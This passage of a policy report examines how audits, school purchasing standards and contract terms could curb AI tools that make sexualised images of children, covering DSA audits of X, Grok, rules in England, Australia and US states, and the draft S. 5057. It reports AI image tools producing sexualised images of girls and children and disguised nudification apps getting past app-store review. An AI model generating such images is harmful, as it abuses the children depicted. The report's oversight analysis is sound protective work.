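In schools, the maker is often a child too, so an age check that keeps a 14-year-old boy out of an app protects the girls in his class from him. But it doesn't help when he borrows his brother's account, or when the maker is 18 or an adult stranger. The study can't show how common each situation is, because its coders did not record whether the harmed child had used the system.

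X's official audit shows that an auditor can miss children who appear in other people's posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest services to pay for an independent audit every year. One article requires platforms to protect "minors, on their service", and *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), by the accounting firm BDO, gives X a positive conclusion on that article for the period to June 2025. BDO noted that X had considered risks to minors in a 2023 assessment, and checked that X removes users under 13 and doesn't show under-18s personalised or unsuitable advertisements. None of the listed checks concerns a child in a picture that someone else has posted.

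Other articles, on assessing and reducing the risks a service creates, could cover that child. BDO gave no conclusion on those articles because the European Commission was already investigating X. BDO could not have caught the surge in Grok images, because the audit period ended six months earlier, but the same checks a year later would still have missed those girls.

Jiao and colleagues want vendors to verify the consent of the person depicted. That is impractical for edits like brightening a group photograph, because the vendor would have to identify everyone in it. A vendor can avoid the problem for nudity by refusing to make any nude pictures from uploaded photographs of real people, though some consenting adults would lose a service they wanted.

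### Five layers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They warn against drawing conclusions about the whole from tests of one component. Training data and models are only two of the eleven kinds of technology that Ding and colleagues map. An audit for nudification could have five layers.

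| Layer | What the vendor would hand over | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Results of lawful tests, with the number and kind of attempts, and a record of how it screened the training data | An accredited testing laboratory |
| Features and defaults | A list of what each type of account can do, and the risk assessment written before launch | Auditors using their own test accounts, including some set up as a 13-year-old's |
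| Complaints | A log showing when each report arrived, what staff decided and when | Auditors sending trial reports, with help from a hotline |
| Distribution | Every app store, reseller, advertisement and business customer | App stores and outside researchers |
| Incident records | Each confirmed case, its cause and the repair | A regulator with access to police and hotline figures |

None of this requires the vendor to hand over illegal pictures, which an auditor generally could not lawfully hold.

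Auditors should explore a product's features and defaults themselves instead of starting from the vendor's description. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* notes that platforms' first assessments under the Digital Services Act paid too little attention to design and included little solid data on whether safeguards worked. In its latest assessment, X acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that X treats such imagery mostly as something made elsewhere. An auditor who accepted that description would have little reason to test Grok.

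An audit can easily test complaint handling poorly. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) quotes the accounting firm EY's check of Facebook's reporting system. EY inspected "a submission" and confirmed that an automatic receipt went out, which doesn't show that anyone looked at the picture. One trial is also too few to reliably detect ignored reports. If a company ignores one report in ten, a single trial report has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while 30 have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰).

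The deadline should also come from outside the company. The law requires Facebook to handle users' complaints in a "timely" way. Holznagel found that the company had defined this as 72 hours, and that EY generally used such definitions without questioning them. Seventy-two hours is far too long for a complaint about a fake nude in a school.

At the distribution layer, auditors would compare what a vendor tells them with what it tells customers. A company may ban nudification in its terms but hint at it in its advertisements. Auditors can find those advertisements in the public ad libraries that EU law requires large platforms to keep. They should also ask which other companies build apps on the vendor's model, and test some of those apps.

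Incident records matter because, as Jiao and colleagues point out, there is no compulsory channel for reporting AI incidents involving children. They suggest recording the child's age band, whether she was depicted, whether she had used the system, and the vendor's place in the supply chain. A regulator could then check whether a vendor's log is complete. Suppose the log has 40 cases, and police and hotlines know of 25 involving the same tool, ten of which are in the log. The vendor has recorded 40% of the cases outsiders know about. If it has recorded the same share of all cases, there were about 100. The real number is probably higher, since serious cases are more likely to reach both lists.

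### How strict should the audit be?

Putting a logo generator through all five layers would be wasteful, so scrutiny should increase with what a tool can do to a picture of a real person, roughly as follows.

| What the tool can do | Scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Make drawings, logos or landscapes, with no uploaded photographs of people | The vendor's own statement, with occasional spot checks |
| Change the light, colour or background in photographs of people | The vendor's own tests by a published method, with outsiders repeating a sample |
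| Realistically change a real person's clothes, body or pose | An outside audit of all five layers before launch and every year |
| The same, with an adult mode or automatic public posting | The same audit, plus continuous monitoring and a regulator's review before launch |

The third row covers photorealistic editing of real people, which Jiao and colleagues want vendors to switch off by default for minors. An auditor would check that default and whether someone with an adult account can use the tool to undress a person in a photo. The tool's grade should depend on what testers can make it do, because a vendor may describe its product as a clothes-fitting app without knowing that it produces nudes.

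Auditors also need to say how far anyone can rely on their result. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so an audit of an image editor could reasonably aim for the second, at which auditors see more private records and rely less on the company's word.

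The Digital Services Act instead bases its obligations on a service's size. Its strictest rules apply to services that 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, visit each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). That makes sense for risks that grow with a service's audience, but a tool with a few thousand users can harm every girl in a school. Indicator counted just over ten million visits worldwide to the ten leading nudification sites in a month, so a company that owned all ten would fall below the threshold. The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services under the strictest rules in August 2026, but as a search engine, so it is unclear how closely the audits will examine its image generator.

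### When to repeat it

An audit can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For an image editor, the conditions would include the version of the model, the filters, who can use the tool and where its pictures appear. A new model, an adult mode, a new way to upload photographs or a move into a social network should trigger a fresh review of the layers affected. A confirmed case involving a child or a sudden jump in use should also trigger one.

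EU law already has a trigger of this kind. Large platforms must assess risks before they introduce a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced that it would investigate whether X had done this before adding Grok's functions. But nobody has defined "critical impact". Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that auditors in at least three first-round audits told companies to write clearer policies on when to assess a new feature. None of those three audits identified a particular launch that should have had an assessment. A fixed list of triggers would leave the vendor much less to decide.

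### Vendors and models out of reach

The makers of dedicated tools won't submit to an audit, but auditing can still hinder them. If app stores, advertising networks and payment firms required photo editors to have a current audit, these makers would have to do without those services or lie to get them. Some will lie, and the disguised apps that WIRED uncovered in November posed as tools that would not have needed an audit, so stores would have to keep checking that an app still does what it did when they approved it.

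Altered open-weight models are harder to audit. Ding and colleagues cite research that found tens of thousands of variants adapted to make intimate images. Auditors could examine the original model before release, including how much retraining it takes to restore its ability to generate adult nudity, which they can test lawfully. They could also ask hosting sites how quickly they remove abusive variants, but nobody can audit a copy on a home computer.

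An audit would therefore miss girls whose classmates use a Telegram bot, a foreign website or a model run at home, but it could protect those whose classmates use ordinary photo editors, face-swap apps or chatbots. No survey has established how large either group is, though the results of the face-swap test in the app stores suggest that the second group is not small.

### What about small firms?

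A fixed audit fee is hardest on small companies. A hypothetical fee of 40,000 euros would take 1% of revenue from a firm with annual sales of four million euros, but a negligible share of Google's. Large companies might even welcome a rule that drove out their smaller competitors.

Developers can share much of the cost of an audit. If 100 apps use the same licensed model, an auditor can test the model once, and each developer can pay only for tests of what it has added or changed. Each finished app still needs a short test, because its developer may have switched off the supplier's filter. A small firm could qualify for a lighter check by removing the ability to change bodies and clothes. A firm whose whole business is fitting clothes to photographs would have to pay for the full audit. That seems fair, since the girls in the photographs bear the risk and get nothing from the sale.

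Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake. A thirteen-year-old can download a small developer's app as easily as a large one's.

### A pass as a shield

Companies use even poor audit results to defend themselves. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because it could not judge ten provisions that the Commission was investigating. It added that the result would otherwise have been "positive with comments". In its official reply, X (2025) repeated that sentence and stressed that the reason for the negative opinion was beyond its control. Both statements were accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that X had nearly passed, even though the ten unjudged provisions included the central duties to assess and reduce risk.

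A public audit summary should therefore begin with what the auditors did not test. The law should also state that passing an audit gives no immunity. Giving vendors some credit for passing is still reasonable, because otherwise they will do the minimum. Under the EU's ban on nudification tools, an authority could count a recent audit as evidence of good safeguards only against the failures the auditors tested for.

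Outsiders must be able to read enough of the report to challenge it. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish a redacted version while boards and, in some cases, regulators see everything. Redaction can turn into secrecy, as in Europe, where the European Ombudsman (2026) criticised the Commission for refusing even to assess whether it could release a report by X on its compliance with EU digital rules. The public version should include failure rates and response times but leave out details that would help people get past a safeguard.

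### Do auditors go easy on the companies that pay them?

In the first round of audits under the Digital Services Act, every company except Wikipedia received a negative overall opinion, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services in scope received one, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

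But one failed duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative, and in X's case the auditor had only left some duties unjudged. The conclusions on individual duties look much more favorable. KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditing firms, found that negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Companies may have improved, or auditors may have become more lenient, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

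The audits seem weaker the more closely researchers examine them. In the first round, Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether companies had written down a procedure for assessing risks. Holznagel found little sign of ambitious testing. EY, KPMG and Deloitte declined to give any opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms. An audit of an image tool that left out the tool's design and operation would be almost worthless.

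X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was stricter. It was the only auditor in that round to reach negative conclusions on a platform's management of risk, even though the Commission was still investigating. X declined to follow its recommendations on risk management and then replaced it with BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions during Commission investigations. The group argues that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this advice, and he is surely right that an open investigation is a reason for auditors to look harder.

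Scott and Jahangir report that FTI, which Pornhub pays to audit it, has now found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub still refuses to check ages across its site, saying that checks would push users to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. So an auditor paid by the company can be strict, but its findings change little unless a regulator acts on them.

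The Digital Services Act bans audit fees that depend on the result, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years and stops it from selling the company related services for a year before and after the audit. But it doesn't stop a company from dropping an auditor whose report it disliked. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping around, other ways of paying auditors, and a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. For image tools, vendors could pay a levy to the regulator, which would choose the auditor and appoint it for a fixed term, so that a vendor could no longer dismiss an auditor for finding that its app makes nude images of children. The regulator might still choose badly or lack experts.

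## What could schools and public bodies require of the vendors they buy from?

Schools buy chatbots, image editors, learning platforms and monitoring software, and they hire companies to photograph pupils. Some of these vendors sell products that can generate sexual images, and others hold photographs that a boy could use to make one. Large vendors want public contracts, so they may fix a fault sooner for a big customer than for a parent. Purchasing rules can't stop a boy from downloading a nudification tool on his own phone, because schools don't buy those tools.

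School software can generate sexualised images even when nobody misuses it. In December 2025 a fourth-grade girl in Los Angeles used design software from her teacher to make a book report cover. She described a character from a children's novel, and the software generated sexualised images of women. CalMatters' *AI images scandalized a California elementary school* reports that other parents got similar results on school-issued laptops. The vendor, Adobe, said it changed the product within 24 hours of hearing about the fault, but it did not answer questions about how it had vetted the tool. The AI feature had been added recently, so a careful review of the original software would have missed it.

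### England's standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, guidance for England updated on 19 January 2026, says products should reliably stop pupils from generating or seeing harmful content, including images. The filters should work on pupils' own phones when they log in through a school account. Products should also record what pupils type and alert staff to attempts to get prohibited content. Suppliers should test every new version before release. A supplier that did all this would probably have caught the fault in Los Angeles.

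However, the filtering standard does not single out edits to photographs of real people. It also covers only products for learners, so it leaves out an image generator sold to teachers, who have photographs of their pupils. Suppliers should provide "sufficient evidence" that they meet the standards, but the guidance doesn't define "sufficient" or appoint anyone to check.

In practice, vendors can assess themselves. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), which sells an AI platform for teachers, published a table explaining how it says it meets each standard. Two of its executives had helped the department develop the standards. The table may be accurate, but a school that relies on it has only the vendor's word. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected many tools in schools would not yet meet the new version.

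Schools can also control which tools their networks allow. *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026), a British guide, lists intimate image abuse among the content that filters should address. Dave (2026), in *What does the Crime and Policing Act 2026, mean for schools?*, advises schools to allow only AI tools they have approved in advance. An approved list suits this problem better than a list of banned sites, because vendors can change their web addresses faster than a school can block them, but it doesn't cover phones using mobile data.

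### Australia's central assessment

Safer Technologies 4 Schools assesses software on behalf of school authorities in Australia and New Zealand. Under the AI requirements in its 2024.1 edition, vendors must test for inappropriate output and for users' attempts to get round the rules (Safer Technologies 4 Schools, 2025). They must also keep users' data out of AI training by default and appoint an ethics lead who is independent of the developers. A 2025.1 edition has since appeared.

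The programme refuses to assess some products. Safer Technologies 4 Schools' *ST4S Excluded / High Risk List*, last updated in April 2025, excludes AI that produces sexual content and services that can digitally recreate a person. It also excludes any use that the EU's AI Act prohibits. The Act's ban on nudification tools applies from 2 December 2026, so the Australian exclusion should also cover them from that date if its wording hasn't changed.

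In the state of Victoria, the Department of Education's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* bars schools from using any tool that these assessments have rated high risk or non-compliant, or whose vendor would not take part. Schools must also tell staff and pupils not to upload pictures of pupils, staff or parents to AI tools, or generate images in their likeness. This second rule most directly addresses the problem of sexual images in schools, though it depends on pupils obeying it. The policy applies to using a tool as well as buying one, so it covers free apps.

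A school without technical staff can use the results, which the New Zealand Ministry of Education's *Choosing safer technologies schools and kura* describes as easily understood reports with advice on reducing risks. But the assessment depends partly on a questionnaire, and Safer Technologies 4 Schools' *ST4S Readiness Check* makes suppliers responsible for the accuracy of their answers. An assessment is valid for two years unless the product changes significantly, according to Safer Technologies 4 Schools' *How long is an assessment valid for?*, and the supplier must report the change. A supplier that adds an image generator in a routine update may not think to report it.

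### American states and districts

FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) counted 71 state bills on AI in teaching by 10 June, of which 11 had become law. None of its summaries of the new laws mentions sexual images. The Idaho Legislature's *Procurement and technology requirements* (2026) requires vendors to disclose whether a product uses generative AI and to give assurances about "data protection, algorithmic transparency, and responsible use". It lets the state publish a list of approved tools but does not appoint anyone to check the assurances.

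Maryland considered an outside check of schools' AI tools but dropped it. The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 720* originally had a university evaluate selected tools each year and help the state certify them. *Amendments to Senate Bill 720* replaced this with a scoring guide that districts apply themselves, with a university's help if they ask. FutureEd still describes the law as supporting certification, which fits the original text better than the amended one. The law took effect on 1 June, and most districts needed AI policies by September, according to Conduit Street's *Deadline for AI Policies in Local Schools Approaches in Maryland* (2026).

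*A Note from Chancellor Samuels* acknowledges that New York City reviews every tool before pupils use it, but only for data privacy and security. An image editor that can undress people in photos could pass that review. For 2026–27 the city has barred pupils from using generative AI up to eighth grade and limited it in high schools. Officials are disabling AI features in 38 products already in use, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). They have not named the products, so other districts can't learn from the decision. Los Angeles has suspended pupils' use of generative AI for the school year, according to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026).

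| Buyer or authority | Rule on images | Evidence from the vendor | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Filter harmful images that pupils make or see | "Sufficient", but undefined | Nobody named |
| Safer Technologies 4 Schools | No AI that makes sexual content or recreates a person | Answers to a questionnaire, including on testing | Central assessors |
| Victoria | No uploading or generating images of pupils, staff or parents | The central assessment | The school |
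| Idaho | None specific | Disclosure and assurances | Nobody named |
| Maryland | None specific | Whatever the scoring guide requires | The district |
| New York City | No generative AI for pupils below ninth grade | A data agreement and proof of security | The city, for privacy and security only |

### A federal purchasing ban: S. 5057

Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (S. 5057) in the U.S. Senate on 21 July 2026. The bill would bar federal agencies from buying or using certain models that generate realistic images or video. Agencies would have 180 days to remove such models from their own systems and make their contractors do the same.

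The bill would bar a model if an agency head, or the head of the government's central purchasing agency, finds that it does not comply with federal guidance on CSAM and NCII. It would also bar a model if a federal court has determined that the model generated child pornography or nonconsensual intimate images of an identifiable adult.

A nudified picture of a fifteen-year-old could fall outside both court grounds. The second ground does not apply if the picture shows nudity but does not meet the legal definition of child pornography, and the third covers only adults. Agencies would then have to rely on the first ground, for which the bill defines CSAM more broadly.

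That ground is hard to apply because the guidance, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggests precautions but sets no pass mark. The bill requires the institute to start work on performance benchmarks within 90 days but gives no deadline for finishing them, so agencies could have to remove models before anyone has settled how to measure them. The institute would also run a voluntary testing programme for vendors.

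The grounds for removal that depend on a court finding are clearer but may rarely apply. Read literally, they require a finding about only one picture, which is very strict for a model with millions of users. But prosecutors usually charge the user rather than the model, and a vendor facing a civil case could settle before the judge makes a finding. A vendor could also avoid removal by repairing the model at its own expense, if the agency allowed it. If no vendor can repair the model, as may happen with an open-weight model, an agency could add its own safeguards and publicly certify that they are sufficient.

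The ban would not cover ordinary public schools, though it should cover federally run schools, such as those for military families. It could still help other pupils because it applies to the model, not just the version sold to the government. A vendor with a poorly safeguarded public product might therefore have to fix it to keep its federal customers. The vendor could argue that extra filters make the government's version a different model, and the bill defines "model" loosely enough to allow that argument.

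The bill would also let people sue if weak safeguards allowed their likeness to be used in child pornography, with fixed damages of $50,000 available. But its only explicit prohibition on private companies concerns products for defeating safeguards, so it is unclear when a careless developer would have to pay.

The bill has one Republican co-sponsor, according to AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026). It was still in a Senate committee in September, according to Policy Soup's *Prohibit the use of certain artificial intelligence models across the Federal Government* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

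### Five contract terms

A district can write requirements into a contract without waiting for a new law. The example terms below do not come from a real contract, and a lawyer would need to adapt them.

| Subject | Illustrative term |
|---|---|
| Editing people | On pupils' accounts, the vendor keeps off any feature that can change the clothes, body or pose of a person in an uploaded photograph. Only the district can turn it on, in writing. |
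| Outside testing | Before launch and every year, the vendor supplies a dated report from an independent tester. It states the version tested, the number and kind of attempts, and the failures. |
| Incidents | The vendor tells the district's named contact within 24 hours of learning that its product may have made a sexual image of a pupil or member of staff. |
| Photographs | The vendor uses pupils' photographs only to provide the service. It does not train AI on them or pass them to others for that purpose, and it deletes them within 30 days of the contract's end. |
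| Suspension | The district can switch off the product or any feature at once, and pays nothing for it until the vendor has repaired the fault. |

The editing term is the easiest to check. A staff member can log in with a test pupil account, upload a photograph of herself and ask the tool to change the colour of her jumper. If the picture changes, the feature is on. This check doesn't involve sexual requests or pictures of children. She should repeat it on a phone and after each major update.

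A district without technical staff can still check whether an outside tester's report is genuine. It can find the tester's phone number independently, call to confirm that the tester wrote the report, and ask who paid for it. The product version named in the report should match the one on the product's settings page. In Australia and New Zealand, a school can look up the product's assessment instead. Judging the quality of the tests requires an expert, whom several districts could share.

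A district can test the vendor's reporting line by sending a message marked as a drill and timing the reply. A quick reply doesn't prove that the vendor will disclose a real incident that embarrasses it. Districts that use the same product should compare the notices they receive, because a vendor may tell one customer about an incident and not another. The 24-hour limit is short because a school needs to preserve evidence before an app deletes it.

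The limit on reusing photographs is the hardest to verify because nobody outside the company can see what it trains on. The district can compare the contract with the vendor's public privacy notice and refuse to sign if they conflict. It can also require a senior executive to sign a yearly statement, which makes lying easier to punish but doesn't help the district detect it. The best protection is to give the vendor fewer photographs. This matters most with school photography companies, which may hold a clear, named portrait of every pupil.

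Several authorities already have rules or recommendations on how vendors reuse data. England's standards require a lawful basis for training on personal data, and a parent's permission for commercial use of a child's work. According to *State K-12 AI Policy in 2026* (2026), a review by the American education policy group ExcelinEd, Alabama recommends a contract clause limiting how vendors use data.

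Before it signs, the district should test the right to suspend by asking the vendor to switch the feature off in a demonstration while a staff member watches from a pupil account. The right covers single features because a school can't easily close its whole learning platform in the middle of term. New York's decision on 38 products suggests that AI features can often be disabled separately.

### Can a small district get these terms?

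A district with 800 pupils has little chance of persuading a large software company to rewrite its contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* warns that many districts lack the capacity to evaluate vendors' claims or negotiate protective contracts, and proposes statewide rules. ExcelinEd wants states to supply ready-made contract language, and its *2026 AI Guardrails Model Policy* offers them minimum requirements for buying, approving and continuing to use AI tools. Public buyers can also borrow contract terms from each other. For example, the *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency covers ready-made AI products that run on the seller's computers.

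Sharing the work also saves money. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), on the House version of the state's bill, estimates a first-year cost to the state of $610,100, including three new posts at about $144,000 each in pay and benefits. If each of Maryland's 24 school systems hired one specialist at that cost, they would together spend about $3.4 million a year. The saving is somewhat smaller than this comparison suggests, because the state's new staff will write guidance and organise training, not test products. Three districts also told the analysts they expected to hire specialists anyway.

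Strict terms can also raise prices or leave schools with fewer products to choose from, as the Maryland analysts note. Outside testing is expensive, and a small vendor may not be able to afford it. Turning a feature off for pupils and letting a customer suspend it should cost very little, so a district with almost no bargaining power should ask for those two terms first. If the vendor refuses both, the district can buy a product without image editing, since few lessons depend on altering a photograph of a real person.

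### Software that monitors pupils

Schools can also buy software that scans what pupils type, search for or view on school accounts and devices, and alerts staff to signs of danger. It could occasionally help staff catch nudification. The boy in Radnor reportedly told friends that he was using a school-issued device, and an alert might have reached an adult before the girls had to report him. But monitoring on school devices doesn't cover what pupils do on their own phones.

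Authorities disagree about whether schools should have such software. Under England's standards, AI products for pupils should log the pupils' requests and alert staff. Safer Technologies 4 Schools won't assess monitoring software, so Australian schools can't rely on its reports for these products. New York City bans staff from using AI to monitor behaviour. Washington State's *SSB 5956*, a bill considered in February 2026, would have stopped districts from relying solely on automated systems to score pupils' risk of misconduct or put them on watchlists.

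Distinguishing a log inside a single image tool from surveillance of everything a pupil does makes these positions easier to reconcile. Suppose 10,000 pupils produce 500,000 searches, messages and documents a day, and five of them involve an attempt to make a sexual fake. Software that catches 90% of attempts and wrongly flags one innocent item in a thousand would raise about 500 false alarms a day and catch four or five real attempts. Checking the alarms at two minutes each would take staff about 17 hours a day. If the same five attempts were among 2,000 requests to one image editor, the same software would raise about two false alarms.

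A false alarm can hurt a pupil, particularly if a teacher treats it as proof, but so can a correct one. If a girl searches for help with a fake nude, staff may find out before she has decided whom to tell. She could get help sooner, but her friends could also learn not to search for help on a school computer.

Monitoring software that saves screenshots may copy the images the school wants to stop. The vendor could then be storing CSAM, and an automatic email could send it to several members of staff. A district that buys such software should require alerts that describe the problem in text, without images. It can check this by triggering an alert with a harmless test phrase and seeing whether the alert includes a screenshot.
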